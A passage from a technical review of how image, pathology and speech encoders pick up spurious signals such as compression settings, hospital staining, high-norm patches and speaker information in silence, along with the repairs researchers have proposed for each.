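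Cramér's V measures how strongly two properties are linked, from 0 for unrelated properties to 1 for the strongest possible link. Its value for compression setting and object class was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces. The two versions also differ in size and content, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the correlations caused the difference in sensitivity.

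The researchers therefore created the correlations themselves. They assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed a chosen proportion of its training photographs with that setting and the rest with random ones. About 45 classes share each setting, so when the proportion is 100%, an encoder that detects the setting can narrow the answer from 1,000 classes to about 45 without recognising anything in the picture.

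When compression was unrelated to class, a classifier could predict the compression setting from the trained encoder only slightly better than chance. As the link between compression and class became stronger, the setting became easier to predict. Accuracy eventually fell on ordinary test photographs but rose on those with the same link.

Encoders trained with a stronger link between compression and class also represented resizing, camera make and lens aperture more clearly, although the researchers had not linked these to class. This suggests that the shortcut encourages an encoder to use fine pixel patterns in general. In an encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet, the settings were easiest to predict from the middle layers and harder to predict from later ones. With a strong link, they kept getting easier to predict towards the end of the network.

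Stojnić and colleagues studied the effect of cameras by training image-text models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The association between caption topic and camera settings (Cramér's V) was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. The encoder trained on the set with the strongest association was the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising objects. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression experiment because the three sets contained different photographs. Neither experiment used self-supervised training, so neither directly explains the traces in DINOv2.

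### Stronger augmentation and a corrective layer

Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders were less sensitive to these traces because their training changes the pictures more. They tested this by training an image-text model with and without the colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale that DINOv2 uses. According to the supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, these augmentations greatly reduced the traces of compression and other processing, but reduced camera traces less consistently. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP has relatively weak traces without such heavy changes.

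Stojnić and colleagues found that the same combination of augmentations also helped a supervised ResNet-50. They then tried a repair for encoders that have already finished training. It multiplies the representation by a matrix, which at first leaves every number unchanged. Training alternates between two steps:

1. A classifier learns to predict the compression setting from the corrected representation.
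2. With the classifier fixed, the program adjusts the matrix to make every setting look equally likely to it. The program also pushes apart the representations of images that share a setting, while keeping each one close to its original.

The researchers repeated these steps ten times. They measured the remaining effect on object recognition as

Δ = |*A*₁ − *A*₂|.

*A*₁ is the accuracy when only labelled photographs of the right class share the query's compression setting, and *A*₂ is the accuracy when only labelled photographs of the wrong classes share it. The camera measure similarly compares how often the encoder finds a photograph's partner among each kind of distractor. The results below are for the ResNet-50, in percentages or percentage points.

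| Repair | Compression predicted | Camera make predicted | Object accuracy | Δ, compression | Δ, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Stronger augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Corrective layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Even both repairs together left traces of compression and camera make that were detectable above chance, which is 16.7% for compression and 11.1% for camera make. The repairs nearly eliminated the effect of compression on recognition but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The corrective layer learned only from differences in compression, yet it also reduced the effect of the camera.

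The researchers added corrective layers to released encoders and tested them on damaged photographs and on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects. Accuracy often improved, especially for image-text models and supervised ConvNeXt networks, but it sometimes fell for DINOv2. DINOv2 relied less on the shortcut, so the correction may have removed useful detail instead, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

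Removing the traces isn't always desirable either. Encoders trained with strong links between compression and class were better at distinguishing generated images from real ones, a task that depends on fine pixel patterns. Training on generated images doesn't avoid the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained an encoder on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. It was still about as sensitive to compression as an encoder trained on ImageNet, perhaps because the generator reproduces traces from its own training data.

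### Why self-supervised encoders keep some traces

Although self-supervised training has no labels that these traces could help predict, it teaches the encoder to match views of the same picture. Two crops of one photograph come from the same camera and the same compressed file. Stojnić and colleagues point out that the shared traces, even if unrelated to the object, can help the encoder match the crops.

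An encoder can lower its contrastive loss substantially by recognizing an image's compression setting. Suppose it must find one crop's partner among 256 candidates, and six settings are equally common. With no information, its loss is ln 256, or about 5.5. If it can identify the setting perfectly, only about 43 candidates remain and the loss falls to about 3.8. The random numbers that Chen, Luo and Li attached to images had a similar effect.

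Blurring and colour changes make camera and compression traces less reliable, which may be why self-supervised encoders retain fewer of them. But the changes are random and don't remove every trace from every crop. Recompressing the two crops with independently chosen settings during training would test this explanation directly. If compression then became harder to predict from the representation, the result would support it.

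### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Hospital technicians cut tissue into thin slices, stain them to make the cells visible and scan them. Methods vary between laboratories, so their slides differ in ways unrelated to disease. Developers train tissue encoders on small pictures cut from the scans, called tiles, and many recent encoders use DINOv2's training method. DINOv2 is among the photograph encoders least sensitive to how an image was made, but several tissue encoders trained with its method very strongly represent which hospital a tile came from.

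*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) tested ten tissue encoders on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2, a self-supervised encoder, identified the centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83.0% of the time.

This affected the errors that a nearest-neighbour classifier made. When the classifier used Phikon-v2 and gave a tile the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the tile's own centre. About a fifth would have come from there if the centre made no difference.

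De Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index to compare the two influences. For each tile, they took the 50 nearest neighbours, then added up the counts over all tiles:

*R* = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

If an average of 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, *R* is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI2-h 0.93 and Virchow2 1.2. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, which means that cancer type influenced its nearest neighbours more than the centre did. However, a neighbour that shares both properties adds to both counts, so it can't be used to tell which property made it close.

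A newer index avoids this. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced it as part of PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. It is

*RI* = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

where *A* counts neighbours of the same class from other hospitals and *B* counts neighbours of a different class from the same hospital. The index ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither. If six of eleven neighbours share both, four belong to *A* and one belongs to *B*, the index is 0.8. It runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with those of the earlier ratio.

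Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested, in a study published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. BIFOLD reports that a classifier could identify the hospital a sample came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the encoders' features. It also describes a model that confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had learned to associate the hospital with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the encoders' robustness ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data.

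BIFOLD also notes that image-text models were among the most robust tissue encoders, the reverse of their ranking for photographs. Training on medical text that describes the disease but not the scanner might explain this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. One exception is MUSK, a tissue encoder trained with text, which scored only 0.366 on PathoROB's Camelyon dataset of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals.

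### What the average index leaves out

The average over PathoROB's datasets can hide very poor results on one of them. Phikon-v2's index averages 0.47, but it is 0.77 on oesophagus tissue and only 0.02 on Camelyon, where almost all the neighbours that the index counts are from the same hospital but of the wrong class.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found another weakness. The index leaves out any tile whose neighbours all share both properties or neither. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed, depending on the encoder, so the scores describe different sets of tiles. The researchers proposed a margin that every tile receives:

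*M* = (*d*ᴮ − *d*ᴬ) / (*d*ᴮ + *d*ᴬ).

*d*ᴬ is a tile's average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and *d*ᴮ is its average distance to the five nearest tiles of another class from the same hospital. If *d*ᴬ is 0.2 and *d*ᴮ is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital affects the tile's representation more than the disease does.

The median margin on Camelyon ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, an image-text model, to −0.44 for Hibou-L. The margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of tiles with Virchow2 and 99.3% with Hibou-L. The new measure ranked the encoders much as the old index did, so it is mainly useful for finding vulnerable tiles.

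Grisi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin was 0.05, higher than that of 11 of the 20 tissue encoders. It separated tumours from normal tissue with 91.9% accuracy, slightly worse than all 20. Training on slides seems to help encoders recognise tumours, but in many cases it also makes traces of the hospital more prominent. One possible reason is that tissue tiles look more alike than ordinary photographs, which would make stain and scanner traces more useful for matching two crops.

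A hospital signature harms a classifier most when it also predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which they gradually strengthened this link. Probes on encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. At hospitals absent from the training data, the correlations were lower, from 0.64 to 0.85, because other differences between hospitals also affected the results.

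Some uses may need only modest precautions. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed well on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

### Removing the hospital signature

Laboratories can adjust the colours of their slides to a common standard, and developers can correct the representations for differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections made after training considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports some loss of performance across hospitals even when the two kinds of correction are combined. A possible reason, according to De Jong and colleagues, is that hospitals treat different groups of patients,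 so features that identify the hospital may also contain information about disease.

Other fixes change the encoder itself. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to the encoder with strong augmentation and found fewer signs in its features of which dataset a tile came from.

SPECTRA, a method from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* (2026), uses slides of the same tissue with different stains and scanners. Each training step takes tiles from 900 places on the slides under two combinations of stain and scanner. Given a tile from the first combination, the encoder has to find the tile from the same place among the 900 in the second. All the candidates share a stain and scanner, so the encoder can't use either to identify the match. In ordinary self-supervised training,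 by contrast, both views come from the same scan. SPECTRA trains small additions to the network, equal to less than 5% of its weights.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, also modified existing encoders. The table compares average PathoROB indices for the five encoders that both studies repaired. The two studies measured slightly different starting values for H-optimus-0.

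| Encoder | Before repair | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Filiot and colleagues raised the average index across ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. They also clustered Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon tiles without using labels. After the repair, the clusters' agreement with the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01 and their agreement with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. None of these hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data. The researchers, who work at the company Waiv, released two of the repaired encoders but not the training recipe, so others cannot apply the repair to their own encoders.

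SPECTRA's code is public, and its slides come from a public dataset prepared at a single institution. Its PathoROB gains are somewhat inflated, because the developers used that benchmark to decide when to stop training. On 38 whole-slide classification tasks, which give more independent evidence, the average AUROC rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. But for four of the encoders, the confidence of classifiers built on them became a less accurate guide to whether their predictions were right.

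On a classification test drawn from TCGA, a large public collection of cancer slides, scores also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. Each tissue-source code in TCGA belongs to a single cancer type, so an encoder that no longer represents the source loses a clue to the diagnosis. SPECTRA's developers could not determine whether the repair had removed only this shortcut or also useful information about the disease.

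## Image regions that lose their meaning as training goes on

Self-supervised image encoders can produce patch features, each of which describes one small region of an image. Software that outlines a tumour, estimates the distance to a wall or follows a cyclist through a video needs this local information. In several encoders, the patch features get worse late in training even though accuracy on ImageNet keeps rising. The usual ImageNet test can't show the decline because it uses a representation of the whole image.

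### How a vision transformer divides a picture

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches that do not overlap, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide. With 16-pixel patches, a 256-by-256-pixel picture gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Most designs add a class token, which starts with the same learned values for every picture and does not correspond to any patch.

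The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 40 in the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. In each block, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. For each token, the network scores how relevant every token is to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to sum information from all the tokens. After the last block, the class token represents the whole image, and the remaining tokens are the patch features.

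Patch features need some of this mixing. A square of brown fur could belong to a dog or a bear, and only its surroundings show which. But too much mixing can produce a patch feature that describes the whole image and contains little information about the patch itself.

To score patch features on segmentation, testers usually train a linear probe to label each part of the picture. For each class, they divide the area the predicted and true regions share by the area the two cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the result is 80/120, or 67%. The average over all classes is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU.

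### High-norm patches and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch features in DINOv2 had far larger norms (vector lengths) than the rest. In the largest model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150, which would be about six patches in an image divided into 256.

These high-norm patches closely resemble their neighbours, as patches of clear sky or plain wall do, and they are more common near the image border. They appeared around the 15th of the 40 blocks, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

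The researchers trained linear models to find out what the two kinds of patch contain. For the classification tests, they picked one patch at random from each picture and used its feature to represent the whole picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Predicted property | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
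| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The high-norm patches had lost much of the information about their position. Their pixels were also harder to reconstruct, with an error about 37% larger than for other patches. Yet a single high-norm patch, usually from the background, often held enough information to identify the model of an aircraft elsewhere in the picture.

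Darcet and colleagues concluded that a large network learns which patches add little information, discards their content, and uses their features to store and process information about the whole image. This does not harm classification, but the features of those patches no longer describe their part of the image.

They fixed this by adding a few tokens, called registers, that give the network other places to store information about the whole image. Registers start with learned values, take part in attention like the other tokens and are discarded at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches. In a test on aircraft, a classifier using a register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in a model without registers, so the information had evidently moved to the registers.

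Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. They raised DINOv2's score on ADE20k, a segmentation test on varied scenes, from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU, and its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. The gain was much larger for LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features without labels. On one set of photographs, adding registers to DINOv2 raised the share of pictures in which LOST located an object correctly from 35.3% to 55.4%. With the original DINO, which has no high-norm patches, the figure was 61.9%. Registers also removed the high-norm patches from OpenCLIP, but LOST's score with that model fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

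Registers also made little difference to ordinary patches. A linear model could predict an ordinary patch's position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them.

### Decay during the training of DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 with four registers, and its patch features deteriorated even though their norms stayed stable. Over a million training steps, a linear probe on the class token grew steadily more accurate on ImageNet. Segmentation of PASCAL VOC photographs from the patch features improved until about step 200,000 and then declined. In the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), segmentation was worse at the end of training than it had been early on.

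A 150,000-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 86.6% on ImageNet, which tests whole-image recognition, and 53.0 mIoU on ADE20k, which tests segmentation. The long run, before any repair, scored 1.6 points higher on ImageNet (88.2%) but 2.7 points lower on ADE20k (50.3 mIoU). These were separate runs, so the length of training may not account for all of the difference.

An earlier attempt to enlarge DINOv2 had a similar result. Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion parameters, scored 42.7 mIoU on ADE20k in the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, while DINOv2 scored 49.5 with 1.1 billion.

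To find the cause, the researchers chose one patch and mapped how similar every other patch was to it. At step 200,000, the similar patches formed a compact area around the chosen one. By step 600,000, many unrelated patches also appeared similar. Over the same period, the patch features became more similar to the class token, which suggests they described the whole image more and their own locations less.

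Other self-supervised methods show the same decline as DINOv3. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed 16 methods through training, and all of them segmented images worse at the end than at some earlier point. Overfitting to the training images doesn't explain the decline, because DINO also lost 4.0 points when the researchers trained and tested it on the same dataset.

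They then looked for a way to choose a better checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from part-way through training, without using labels. Their measure is

DSE = *M*(inter) − *M*(intra) + *λM*(dim).

The program sorts patch features into clusters. *M*(inter) measures how far the features are from other clusters, *M*(intra) how widely each cluster spreads, and *M*(dim) how many dimensions the features use. The constant *λ* puts *M*(dim) on the same scale as the other terms. A high overall value means compact, well-separated clusters that have not collapsed into a few dimensions.

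On PASCAL VOC, choosing checkpoints by this measure raised a small DINO model from 45.8 to 56.3 mIoU and MoCo v3 from 5.9 to 42.0, but MAE only from 47.9 to 48.9. The average gain over all 16 methods and four datasets was 3.0 points, or about 2.0 without MoCo v3. The measure also tracked DINO's segmentation scores poorly during training, so it is not reliable for every method.

### Gram anchoring

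Siméoni and colleagues wanted the later network's better recognition together with the earlier network's cleaner patch features. They therefore used an early checkpoint as an extra teacher, but only for the similarities between patches. Their added loss is

*L*(Gram) = ‖ *X*ₛ*X*ₛᵀ − *X*ɢ*X*ɢᵀ ‖².

*X*ₛ is a table of the current network's patch features for one image, with a row for each patch. *X*ɢ is the same table from the early checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. The raised T means that the table's rows and columns are swapped. Each row is a vector of length 1, so the product *X*ₛ*X*ₛᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. This product is called a Gram matrix. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the current network's Gram matrix and the Gram teacher's.

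Suppose an image has only two patches, one of a dog and one of grass. If their similarity is 0.2 for the Gram teacher and 0.6 for the current network, the difference is 0.4. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × 0.4², or 0.32. Each patch's similarity to itself is always 1, so it adds nothing to the loss.

The loss depends only on the similarities between patches, so it would stay the same if training rotated all the features together. The network can therefore keep changing what its features represent.

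The researchers switched this loss on after a million steps, when the patch features had already deteriorated. Segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000 steps. They also replaced the Gram teacher with the latest version of the main teacher every 10,000 steps, up to three times.

A second version gave the Gram teacher each image at twice the usual resolution, then shrank the resulting feature map to the normal size. Shrinking the map averages out some of the noise and gives a cleaner target. The last column of the table is the error in estimating distances in indoor scenes, so lower is better.

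| Gram teacher | Resolution | ImageNet (%) | ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000 | double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000 | double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

At normal resolution, anchoring brought segmentation back to about the level of the 150,000-step run and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.2 points. The cleaner target raised segmentation by another 2.1 points, putting it above its level before the decline.

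Gram anchoring needs a checkpoint from before the decline, and a teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results. The method holds the similarities in place but does not remove whatever disturbs them. When the researchers later trained the network on larger images, they had to use Gram anchoring again to prevent another drop.

The smaller DINOv3 models did not need Gram anchoring, because their patch features did not lose meaning as training went on. They learned from the finished 7-billion-parameter model, which stayed fixed. Their smaller size or the fixed teacher could be the reason, but the experiment did not vary the two separately.

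### Whether every transformer needs registers

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on high-norm patches with more models and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. A linear model identified the position of an ordinary patch 45.5% of the time and that of a high-norm patch 7.6% of the time. High-norm patches were better than ordinary ones for classifying the whole image.

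Model size was a poor predictor of which models had the problem. Small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labels, had high-norm patches, but the small and base versions of DINOv2 did not. The pattern was partly reversed in PVT, a supervised design that reduces the number of patches in stages, where high-norm patches retained their position information perfectly but were worse than ordinary patches for classification.

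Adding registers improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points for all four sizes of DINOv2. The small and base models gained about as much as the larger ones even though they had no high-norm patches to remove, so removing those patches can't be the only reason accuracy improved.

Early results for DINOv3 support the same conclusion. After 150,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 mIoU on ADE20k with registers and 53.2 without any measure against high-norm patches. Siméoni and colleagues kept the registers because the model had the cleanest norms and slightly better ImageNet accuracy with them.

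Registers also do not have to be part of training. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to add them to a finished DINOv2 model and move the large activations into them. It also describes replacing the combined contribution of four trained registers with that of a single constructed token. The two contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.834. The paper suggests that trained registers may mainly serve to hold large activations.

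Holding large activations is a more modest role than storing and processing information about the whole image. The same token may do both. But if the network mainly needs somewhere to put large activations, the whole-image information in high-norm patches could be a by-product.

### How patches exchange information

Three studies from 2026 look for the cause in the way tokens mix, and each proposes a different repair.

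In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) took ImageNet pictures with one marked object and found the patch whose feature was most similar to the representation of the whole image. They then counted how often that patch was inside the box around the object. For a transformer trained on labels, it was inside only 42.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, a convolutional network without attention. Registers removed the transformer's high norms, but it still scored 41.5%. The original DINO, which has no high-norm patches, scored 45.3% as a transformer and 71.1% as a ResNet.

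When Shi and colleagues covered the half of the patches most similar to the class token, accuracy on ImageNet did not fall. Covering the least similar ones reduced it sharply. The object was therefore still essential to recognition, but its information had spread into background patches. They call this lazy aggregation and argue that it happens because a loss on the whole image doesn't constrain where the evidence stays, and attention can move it anywhere.

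They tested this by limiting attention to small windows. With windows in every layer of a small transformer, the most similar patch was on the object 59.8% of the time, up from 50.1%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Their proposed fix, LaSt-ViT, leaves attention unchanged and builds the class token from patch features that change little under a smoothing filter. They report improvements on 12 benchmarks.

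In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) instead blame the standard transformer's use of the same weights for the class token and the patch tokens, which serve different purposes. They found that the network partly separates the two by itself, because a step that rescales the tokens just before attention brings the similarity between the class token and the patches close to zero or below.

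They then gave the class token its own weights for some operations. In a large DINOv2 model, separate rescaling alone raised the average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, with only 0.05% more parameters. Separating other layers as well helped in the first half of the network but not in the second. The best version scored 2.2 points higher than the original model, with 8% more parameters and no extra computation. All these models already used a different remedy for high-norm patches, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from that remedy.

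In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) changed how the network turns attention scores into weights. The usual rule, softmax, gives every token at least a little weight. Su used a rule called entmax-1.5, in which a token with score *z* gets the weight

[(*z* − *τ*)/2]², or zero if *z* is below *τ*.

The threshold *τ* is set so that the weights add up to 1. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0, so the least relevant token contributes nothing.

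Su trained small DINO models for 200 epochs on ImageNet with this change and with two of the other repairs. The last three columns are segmentation scores in mIoU.

| Change to DINO | ImageNet (%) | PASCAL VOC | ADE20k | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Separate layers for the class token | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
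| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

Sparse attention gave the best segmentation on all three datasets, while registers lowered two of the scores. Registers or separate layers did slightly better at estimating depth. Su tested only one small design and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. This version of DINO has no high-norm patches, so sparse attention must have helped in some way other than removing them.

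### Where the explanations conflict

Studies differ on when the problem starts. Shi and colleagues found that the most similar patch was usually in the background from the beginning of training, and the share on the object rose only from about 42% to 44% afterwards. High-norm patches appear only after a third of DINOv2's training, and DINOv3's segmentation improves for 200,000 steps before it declines. A constant bias toward the background can't by itself explain a later decline, though it could make one possible. However, Shi and colleagues followed a network trained on labels, so their result may not apply to DINOv3.

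Attention can't be the whole cause either. Nine of the 16 methods that Dai and colleagues examined used ResNets, which have no attention or class token, and these also declined. Attention may still make the decline worse. Choosing a better checkpoint gained less than a point on PASCAL VOC for eight of the nine ResNet methods, while four of the five gains above five points were in transformers. Limiting the range of attention does not reliably prevent the decline. EsViT, one of those four transformers, limits attention to windows and still gained 5.5 points from an earlier checkpoint.

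Dai and colleagues also found that MoCo v3's patch features collapsed into fewer dimensions, whereas DINO's stopped separating the classes clearly, so a single explanation may not cover both.

The studies also differ on whether whole-image information in patches is harmful. Su found that the class token matched the object best in the early layers, but the features from those layers were much worse for segmentation than those from deeper layers. Attaching the class token to every patch feature improved segmentation and largely made up for the decline in the last layers. These results fit better with the view that patches fail when whole-image information replaces local detail or spreads to patches where it doesn't belong. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that patches fail because they contain too much of this information.

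Some of these explanations are compatible. High-norm patches look like an extreme form of the mixing that affects other patches more mildly, which would explain why removing them helps but doesn't stop the decay. A direct test would apply registers, separate layers, sparse attention and Gram anchoring to the same large model over a million steps. None of these studies did that, and the one that compared three of the repairs didn't reach the scale where DINOv3's problem became serious.

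### Position that leaks into the features

Attention does not account for the order of patches, so a transformer needs a positional encoding, a signal that indicates where each patch belongs. Traces of this signal can remain in the patch features. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear models to predict a patch's coordinates from its feature. They used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout, so that a patch's content would reveal little about its position.

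The predictions were scored by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. The small DINOv2 scored 0.86, a small DINOv3 model 0.97 and MAE 0.79. CLIP and three other encoders trained with labels or captions scored from 0.07 to 0.21. SAM, which started as a masked autoencoder and then learned segmentation from labelled examples, scored 0.77. Its result could come from either stage, so the scores do not show a clear-cut difference between supervised and self-supervised training.

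A few of the numbers in DINOv2's patch features rose almost steadily across the picture, whatever it showed. DINOv3's high score is surprising, because its designers chose a position encoding based on the distances between patches and varied it at random during training. But the network applies that encoding in every block, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that the traces of position grew stronger from block to block. In DINOv2, which adds its position encoding once at the start, the traces in individual numbers grew weaker.

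To label microscope images of battery electrodes, a user marks a few small areas as particle or pore, and a classifier labels the rest. When the classifier used DINOv2's features, some of what it learned was the position of the marks, and it failed to recognise some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image.

To fix this, the researchers replaced the positional encoding with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches as they get farther apart and has no fixed starting corner. They then trained the altered network to reproduce the original features, leaving out the four numbers that most strongly encoded position. On the microscope images, *R*² fell below zero for both DINOv2 and DINOv3, and the segmentations became much more even. The repaired DINOv2 scored about the same as the original on standard segmentation tests.

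The change has drawbacks. For an image 1,500 pixels wide, it raised the network's memory use from 240 to 765 megabytes. On enlarged photographs, the network's features followed local colour and texture more than whole objects. Position can also be useful, as in images of layered materials. Darcet and colleagues counted the loss of position information in high-norm patches as damage, which is reasonable for photographs, where the sky is usually at the top, but that information is misleading for a uniform slice of metal.

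*ElasticDino* (Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding that some patterns in the features don't come from the picture. It examined areas of nearly constant colour in ImageNet photographs. Features that varied there because of the picture would follow its faint variation, but DINOv3's feature dimensions correlated with each other (0.30) much more than with the image (0.12). DINOv2 gave almost the same result. The researchers attribute these patterns to both positional encoding and stored whole-image information, but their test can't distinguish between the two.

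Another correction takes less computation and starts by running pure noise through the encoder. Noise contains no objects, so any regular pattern in its features is probably a bias of the network. *INSID3* (2026) estimated this bias for DINOv3 from one noise image and removed it from the features of real images. This raised segmentation from 54.5 to 57.6 mIoU. Averaging the features of 12 flipped and distorted views reached 56.5 and took far more computation.

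### Speaker information in silence

The speech encoder HuBERT divides a recording by time instead of by area. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) asked where in a recording it stores information about the speaker. They cut each recording's representation into ten equal parts and trained a classifier to identify the speaker, with a learned weight for each part. The last part received the most weight, and it tended to contain the most silence. When they shuffled the parts before encoding, the same piece of sound still received the most weight, so its content mattered, not its position.

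They then added silence one tenth as long as the recording and trained classifiers on one part at a time. The table shows the share of speakers that each classifier identified correctly.

| Where the silence was added | Silent part alone | Each of the ten original parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 41.8–44.0% |
| At the start | 49.9% | 33.7–41.6% |
| At the end | 53.6% | 35.4–43.3% |

The added silence contained no voice, so the encoder must have moved the speaker information there from the rest of the recording. When the silence was at the start, identifying the speaker from each of the original parts also became less accurate, by up to about 8 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that speaker information from the other parts collects in the silent part.

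Adding silence also helped when the classifier used the whole recording. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.4% for the base HuBERT and from 73.9% to 74.8% for wav2vec 2.0, but only from 89.0% to 89.2% for the large HuBERT. Twice as much silence lowered accuracy in all three.

Silence closely resembles high-norm patches in one respect. Both encoders store information about the whole input in places with little content of their own, where a classifier can read it better than elsewhere. The added silence also works somewhat like a register, because it is an empty place that draws information away from the parts that contain speech.

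The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. Feng and colleagues did not report unusually large norms in silent stretches or test whether those stretches had lost local information, though silence contains little to begin with. They also did not track the effect through training, as researchers did for DINOv2 and DINOv3. A HuBERT model that had completed only one round of training already relied most on silence, so there is no sign that the effect arises late.

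The consequences also differ between images and speech. A high-norm patch damages a map that needs accurate features at every location, but few systems need a description of silence. Speech models are at risk when a program removes pauses before encoding to save time. In the researchers' tests, speaker accuracy was 30% to 50% lower on recordings with less than about 5% silence than on the others. Recordings with few pauses may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that trimming would cause such a loss.

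Feng and colleagues suggest that added silence could help separate the speaker's identity from the words. This would work only if the parts with speech kept information about the words while losing information about the voice. They measured only how well each part identified the speaker, not whether it kept information about the words.

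## Sound recognition when sounds overlap or echo

Sound encoders also produce patch features, but a linear probe usually uses a single summary of the whole clip. When sounds overlap, that summary can omit one that the patch features still record. Some failures on these recordings therefore result from using the summary, while others occur because the encoder never learned to represent the sound.

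### From a clip to one summary

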